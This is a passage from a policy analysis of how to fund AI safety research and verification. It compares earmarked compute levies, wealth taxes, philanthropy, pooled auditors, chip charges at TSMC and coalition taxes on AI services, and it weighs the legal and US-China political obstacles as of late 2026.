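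The same year, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn later as drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their conclusion. The economist Mary Olson also linked faster reviews to more reports of serious side effects.

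This evidence is more about deadlines than fees, and a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might have made the same mistakes. But the companies got those deadlines in return for paying the fees. An AI testing body that charged developers would be safer if it never negotiated its fees and the speed of its tests together. It would also have far fewer payers than the FDA. If one developer covered a third of the budget, its complaints to legislators would be hard to ignore.

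### Rules that protect a fund

Most of the protection has to be in the law that creates the levy, before anyone depends on the money.

The legislature should set the rate, or a formula for it, so that the safety body doesn't have to bargain with the companies. A formula can also remove the body's financial interest in the growth of computing. If the law fixes the yield at $1 billion and sets the rate by dividing that amount by the previous year's computing, the rate falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent when computing doubles, and the body gets no more than before.

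A board that neither ministers nor companies control would then decide who gets grants. It might have nine members serving single six-year terms, with three leaving every two years so that no government could replace the whole board at once. Members would have to give up shares in AI companies. Because the field is so small, it would be harder to find nine competent people who have never worked for an AI developer and don't hope to.

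Reserves can cover spending in years when income falls. A fund that receives $1 billion a year and spends $800 million saves $600 million in three years. If its income then halves, the savings cover the $300 million annual shortfall for two years. But legislators may be tempted to spend a large reserve on other things. In 2017 Connecticut filled part of a budget gap with more than $100 million from an energy-efficiency fund that electricity customers had paid for. Money in a trust outside the treasury is harder to divert, though a legislature that can create a trust can usually change its terms.

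Multi-year grants protect researchers' independence. If the fund promises a laboratory $2 million a year for five years and sets aside the whole $10 million at the start, nobody can cut the laboratory's funding over an embarrassing result in year two. But $100 million would then start only ten such projects, compared with 50 if the fund paid one year at a time.

### Paying without a new tax

The table compares an earmarked levy with the main alternatives. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside an AI company and see its models before release. A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extreme profits it later earns.

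| Source | Possible size | Speed | Stability | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked levy | $100 million to $10 billion a year | A year or more after the law passes | Follows the tax base, unless there are reserves | Depends on the safeguards |
| Ordinary budgets | Whatever legislators will vote for | One budget cycle | Open to cuts every year | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers |
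| Assessed contributions from states | Hundreds of millions, judging by arms control | Years, since it needs a treaty | Good until a large member stops paying | Good towards companies, weaker towards large members |
| Philanthropy | Possibly billions | Weeks or months | Depends on a few donors | Weak if the donor's wealth is in AI |
| Company-paid auditors | The cost of the audits | Months | Good if the law requires audits | Weak if the company picks the auditor |
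| Embedded evaluators | Small | Weeks | The company can end it, unless a law says otherwise | Depends on who pays them and what they may publish |
| Windfall clause | Nothing now, perhaps huge later | Unknown | Poor | Good if a separate trust holds the money |

Speed is the strongest argument for relying on donors. Harris and Deb want foundations to set up an interim international AI institution immediately, because governments could take years or even decades to agree on a permanent one. The interim body couldn't inspect anyone without permission, but it could develop methods and train staff for an institution that can.

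Donations could also be very large, because AI has made some of the donors rich. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Fortune put the company's value at $965 billion in June 2026. If the founders owned a tenth of it, their pledge would be worth about $77 billion, and 1.3 percent of that would cover a $1 billion safety budget for a year. In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", with no fixed timetable. Neither promise includes a set amount for safety research. Each also depends on the share price of a company that independent researchers ought to be free to criticise, a closer dependence than any tax would create.

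Company-paid auditors have a similar conflict, but there is good evidence on how to reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. For a random half, the state regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants then polluted less.

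AI developers could likewise pay into a pool that a regulator would use to hire their auditors or embedded evaluators. These payments would amount to a small regulatory levy, though a government might find it easier to pass if it were called an audit rule. Rechecking the auditors' work would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney again. A second evaluator would need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

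States that pay assessed contributions have no commercial interest in the result of an inspection, but the largest have a political interest. The United States is due to pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, so on the same scale it would owe $22 million of a $100 million verification budget. If it paid late, donors or a levy could cover the gap for a year or two, which is a reason for a verification body to have more than one source of income.

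Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at Oxford, proposed the windfall clause in 2020. Under their illustrative rates, a company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, and 20 percent of profits in the next band. World output is about $110 trillion, so a company with a $200 billion profit would owe 1 percent of the $90 billion above the first threshold, or $900 million. A company with a $2 trillion profit would owe about $190 billion.

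The promise is easy to sign because it costs a company almost nothing today, but no leading developer seems to have signed it. A developer would owe nothing while it was losing money, and the largest payments would come only after AI had transformed the economy. Most of the safety research would need to be finished by then.

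## What stands in the way of an international agreement?

An international tax on billionaires or computing power would depend heavily on the United States and China. The two countries have more than half of the world's billionaire wealth and about four fifths of its AI computing power, and neither government has proposed taxing that wealth or computing power to pay for AI safety.

### Where the wealth and the chips are

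The Swiss bank UBS (2026) put the wealth of the world's billionaires at a record $19.7 trillion in December, close to Forbes's total. U.S. billionaires hold about 44 percent of that, according to Fakti's *For the First Time Ever, the Number of Billionaires Has Surpassed 3,300*. China's share is about 11 percent, based on Forbes's world total and the country figures in Fadhlurrahman (2026), *Top 10 Countries With The Most Billionaires Worldwide, May 2026*.

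Computing is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, though some of their data centres are abroad.

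Chip production depends on even fewer companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects China's main producer, Huawei, to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

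The table combines these sources with the billionaire counts in Eastern Eye's *Billionaire wealth doubles in a decade as global fortunes approach $20trn*.

| | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billionaire wealth, May 2026 | $8.8 trillion | $2.2 trillion | About $9 trillion |
| Billionaires | 1,009 | 562 on the mainland | India 211, Germany 193, Switzerland 91, UK 90 |
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5, a few other places 1 each |
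| New AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Production of leading AI chips | Designs most of them, makes few | A small share | Taiwan makes almost all |

The American lead in data centres may not last. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and local opposition are slowing construction in the United States, while China and the Gulf states are trying to attract or build more data centres.

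If the United States and China both refused to join a charge on the use of compute, the other countries could tax only about 18 percent of it. A 0.2 percent charge would then raise $180 million a year, instead of the $1 billion it would raise on all $500 billion of computing. In practice, the American government can therefore veto a worldwide charge.

The United States has much less power to block a wealth tax. Billionaires outside the two countries have about $9.2 trillion. By Zucman's method, a 2 percent minimum tax on them would raise $156 billion, or $124 billion if a fifth were lost to evasion. The United States could weaken the tax by welcoming billionaires trying to avoid it, but even a tenth of that revenue would exceed the largest reference sum.

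Because AI compute and chip production are concentrated in a few countries, an agreement wouldn't need many members. Together, the United States and China could cover 82 percent of AI compute, and the United States and Taiwan could tax nearly every leading AI chip. The UN tax talks, by contrast, are trying to satisfy almost 200 countries, most of which have few billionaires and hardly any AI chips.

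### The legal barriers

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. Suppose two states have five million people each, but billionaires in one are worth $500 billion and those in the other $5 billion. If each state had to supply $100 million, the rate would be 0.02 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. In a state without billionaires, nobody would owe the tax, so the state could never supply its share. A federal wealth tax is therefore practical only if the courts decide that it isn't a direct tax, and scholars disagree about whether it is one. Some argue that the framers meant the term to cover only taxes on land and on each person.

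The Sixteenth Amendment, adopted in 1913, exempts taxes on income from this rule. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether this exemption also covers a founder's gains on shares she hasn't sold. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned part of an Indian company that sold farm tools. Under a 2017 law, they owed about $15,000 in tax on their share of profits that the company had kept. The Court upheld the tax 7–2, reasoning that the company had received the income and Congress could attribute it to the shareholders.

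In Moore v. United States (2024), the Supreme Court's majority said it wasn't ruling on taxes on wealth or on the rising value of property. But four of the nine justices wrote that the Sixteenth Amendment covers only income that someone has received, so opponents of a federal wealth tax would need only one more vote. Estate taxes and charges on chips or electricity are more likely to survive a legal challenge, because the courts treat them as indirect taxes, which only have to apply the same rules in every state.

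French judges worry most about taxing owners who lack the cash to pay. In 2012 the Constitutional Council ruled that a wealth tax with rates of up to 1.8 percent needed a cap linked to the taxpayer's income, or something with the same effect. It also stopped the government from counting profits kept inside a company as the owner's income. France later capped a household's combined income and wealth taxes at 75 percent of its income. If that cap applied to a founder with €5 billion of shares and a salary of €300,000, she would owe at most €225,000, instead of the €100 million due under Zucman's 2 percent tax. Supporters of Zucman's tax reply that the old wealth tax covered hundreds of thousands of households, while theirs would correct an inequality that favours the very richest. The Council might accept this argument, but no government has yet tested it.

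In 1995 Germany's Constitutional Court found the country's wealth tax unlawful because the tax office used decades-old values for land but market prices for shares. Parliament didn't reform the tax, so Germany stopped collecting it after 1996. The court also suggested in 1995 that taxes shouldn't take much more than half the return on wealth, but in 2006 it said there was no such general limit. A new tax therefore looks possible if officials can value land, listed shares and private companies consistently. However, the constitution gives wealth tax revenue to the German states, so the federal government couldn't simply earmark it for an international body.

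An EU-wide tax would need all 27 member states to agree, but the EU can sometimes charge a fee without unanimity. It created the fee for supervising large platforms as part of the Digital Services Act, which needed only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of member states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A fee covering the AI Office's enforcement costs could probably pass the same way. A fee that also funded basic safety research would look more like a tax, and a company could challenge it on that ground.

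Tax treaties are a bigger obstacle to taxing wealth than to taxing compute. More than 3,000 treaties between pairs of countries mainly cover taxes on income and sometimes on capital, and mostly exclude sales taxes and charges on electricity. Pinner (2026), in *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*, reported in August that some states want the UN convention to oblige its members to bring their treaties into line with it. Amending the treaties one at a time would take many years. But since 2017, about 100 governments have used a single agreement to amend many of their treaties at once, mainly to prevent tax avoidance, and they could do something similar here.

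Congress has also opposed letting the United Nations tax Americans. A 1999 law allowed the United States to pay its overdue UN contributions only if the UN had not taxed Americans or officially promoted a plan to do so. The law exempted the World Intellectual Property Organization, which is funded by fees. The condition applied only to those payments, so it doesn't permanently ban a levy, but Congress could easily impose a similar condition again. The safest design is for Congress to tax American companies itself and then pay a contribution.

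### The politics in late 2026

President Trump told an economic summit in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations. These statements leave room for national rules, but very little for a levy that an international body designs or collects.

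Some of the countries that oppose the UN tax convention are also part of the AI chip supply chain. The eight states that voted against its terms of reference include the United States, Japan and South Korea, according to Bajpai. South Korea makes memory for AI chips, and Japan supplies many of the materials and machines used to make the chips. Taiwan, where the chips are made, isn't a UN member, so a convention open to every UN member would still leave it out.

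The convention's supporters haven't settled what it should require, either. *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, says the revised draft published on 16 November leaves several of the most important questions unresolved. Eurodad, which campaigns for a strong treaty, accuses European governments of trying to strip the convention of content.

Rivalry with China makes it harder for Washington to accept anything that burdens American developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.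 Neither government is likely to welcome foreign officials counting its chips while it is trying to limit what the other knows about them.

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* lists risk management and model testing among the dialogue's subjects, but the sources mention no levy or shared budget. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the two countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents, but not talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, thinks both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report such incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff. Each government could pay those staff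 from its ordinary budget.

Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current US-China relationship allows. The November meeting supports his caution, because Trump and Xi agreed there that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this. A levy would need a much fuller agreement, with its rate, base and payment dates all in writing.

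The people who would pay the tax are another obstacle. UBS identified 440 billionaires who back high-risk ventures and are together worth $5.6 trillion. Fakti reports that nearly 40 percent of that wealth, or roughly $2.2 trillion, is linked to AI. A 2 percent tax on that part would be about $45 billion a year, which gives these billionaires a strong motive to fight it, as others did in California. Axios reported that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos argues doubling his taxes wouldn't help a teacher in Queens.

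Some AI leaders are more open to a tax. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned billionaires that if they don't support a good tax on AI wealth, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". OpenAI published a plan in April that included taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labour. These positions could divide the opposition within the United States. But both companies present such taxes mainly as a way to share AI's gains, and neither has asked other governments to adopt them.

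Poorer countries have stronger reasons than rich ones to want a treaty, but they have different plans for the money. Bajpai cites an estimate that lower-income countries lose $47 billion a year to tax abuse, equal to 49 percent of their public health budgets, compared with 9 percent in rich countries. Jamaica's delegate said at the UN talks that a single hurricane had destroyed the equivalent of 40 percent of her country's output, National Herald reported. A government in that position will understandably put hospitals and rebuilding before research on AI.

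These countries would also collect very little themselves. Damluji estimates that residents of sub-Saharan Africa would pay only 0.4 percent of a billionaire tax, or $1 billion out of $250 billion. African governments therefore have good reason to demand a share of what richer countries collect and a say in how it is spent. The United States has objected to the UN talks partly because they no longer require consensus.

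One compromise on voting comes from the fund that helps poorer countries stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its executive committee has seven members from richer countries, which provide the money, and seven from poorer ones. A contested decision needs a majority of each group, so neither can decide how to spend the money without support from the other.

### One state acting alone

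A single government could start immediately, with no negotiations. It needn't be a large one, as Virginia's electricity tax on data centres shows.

Other countries could enjoy the research without paying for it, but that matters less if the danger is as large as Jones assumes. On his figures, Americans alone face an expected loss of about $1.7 trillion a year, so a $1 billion programme would be worth its cost to them if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percent:

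$1 billion / $1.7 trillion ≈ 0.06 percent

Britain has about a fifth of the population, so if a life is valued the same there, the same programme would have to cut the risk by about 0.3 percent to be worth it for Britain alone. If the risk were one in a million over two decades, neither country could justify the whole cost by itself. Someone who thinks the risk is high therefore has less reason to wait for a treaty before funding research.

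A country acting alone cannot verify AI development in other countries. An American agency can require tests in California and a British one can inspect a data centre in Wales, but neither can enter a site in Inner Mongolia. National taxes could still pay to develop inspection methods before any state agreed to use them abroad.

### A charge where the chips are made

Taiwan could collect a charge on AI chips almost by itself, since so many of them come from TSMC. The rate would be small. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the power of 17.1 million of the Nvidia chips that were the standard for AI a few years ago. The total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so the latest year added about

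17.1 million − (17.1 million / 3.3) ≈ 11.9 million

A charge of $84 on each of these would have raised $1 billion, while an H100 has typically sold for more than $25,000. If growth continued at that pace, the following year would add about 39 million, and a charge of $25 each would raise about the same amount.

This design makes it hard to free ride on the payment, even by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and TSMC would have added the charge to most of them before they left the factory. Collecting the charge would also produce a list of chips, which inspectors could use to start a registry. Huawei's Chinese-made chips would escape the charge, but they are a small part of the total. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make only about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia by 2028 if it can't get foreign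 memory.

Taiwan has little reason to give the money away, though. It would risk angering its main customers in order to fund a body it might not be able to join. It also depends on the United States for weapons and political support, so it would be unlikely to go against Washington. In practice, Taiwan would therefore need American consent, even though it could write the law alone.

The United States could instead tax AI chips when they enter the country, since the Constitution allows taxes on imports. That would cover most of the 72 percent of compute that ends up there, leaving Taiwan to tax the rest. As TSMC makes more chips in its American factories, Congress would have to adjust the tax to cover them. China would probably object to the United States and Taiwan gaining any new power over chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is already 2.7 times as exposed to disruption of the semiconductor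 supply as the United States.

### A group of states taxing AI services

States that buy AI services could tax them without the consent of the states that sell them. Irwin and colleagues accept that the United States and China could use their economic power to defeat a token tax in a small country. They propose a regional "coalition of the willing" in response, and point out that the EU passed its data-protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. The tax would apply only to AI companies with revenue above a set level, to avoid hurting small local firms.

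An EU token tax would need unanimity, so Ireland or another country that hosts large American companies could block it. Both of the EU laws used as a comparison passed by a qualified majority, which makes the comparison weaker than it looks. A smaller group of EU members could go ahead alongside Britain, Brazil or India, with each country passing its own version of the same tax. The group would need enough customers that AI companies wouldn't consider leaving.

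This design deals well with competition over the tax base. A country that stays out can't attract the revenue by setting a lower rate, because the tax depends on where the customer is. A tax of 2.5 percent would raise $1 billion a year if customers in the group buy $40 billion of AI services annually, but only $100 million if they buy $4 billion. Irwin and colleagues give no estimate of the revenue, and AI companies publish too little about their sales in each country for anyone to make a good one.

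American retaliation is the biggest threat to an agreement. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so American companies would pay most of the tax even at a uniform rate. The US government would probably treat it as another digital services tax and threaten tariffs, and each member country would be tempted to drop the tax in exchange for a tariff exemption.

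Members could reduce that temptation by charging less and spending the money visibly on testing the products they tax. A fee of 0.25 percent on $40 billion would raise $100 million, enough to pay for a shared testing institute. Washington might not tolerate such a fee either, but it would be much easier to defend as a cost of market access than a tax whose proceeds went into national budgets.

### National taxes and a voluntary share

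The least demanding agreement would have each government promise a fixed amount to a common body and raise the money however it liked. France could tax luxury assets, for example, while Britain could pay from its ordinary budget. This would avoid nearly all the legal barriers, since no country would have to change its treaties or let an international body tax its citizens.

Two or three states could begin, and refusal by the largest would cost the others surprisingly little. Suppose members share a $100 million budget in proportion to their billionaires' wealth. A country with 3 percent of that wealth would owe $3 million a year if everyone took part. If the United States and China, with 55 percent between them, stayed out, the others would have to cover their shares, and the country's bill would rise to

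$3 million / 0.45 ≈ $6.7 million

A finance ministry wouldn't need a new tax to cover that amount. If the total were $10 billion, the country's share would be about $670 million, and its government would be far more likely to ask why other countries weren't paying.

This design doesn't force anyone to contribute, so its main weakness is free riding. Conditional promises can help. Twenty governments might each offer $5 million a year on condition that at least 15 of them pay. No government would risk paying alone, and the last few to decide would know that refusing could end the project. A stricter version could reserve benefits for contributors. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, banned trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave even reluctant governments a reason to sign. Members of an AI agreement could similarly share test results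 only with one another, or refuse to export AI chips to outsiders. The chip restriction would do little without Taiwan and the United States.

A common body of this kind could fund research and test any model companies were willing to provide, but it would be much less useful for verification. If the United States and China stayed out, its members would have at most about 18 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022, and inspectors would have no right to enter most of the data centres where companies train frontier models.
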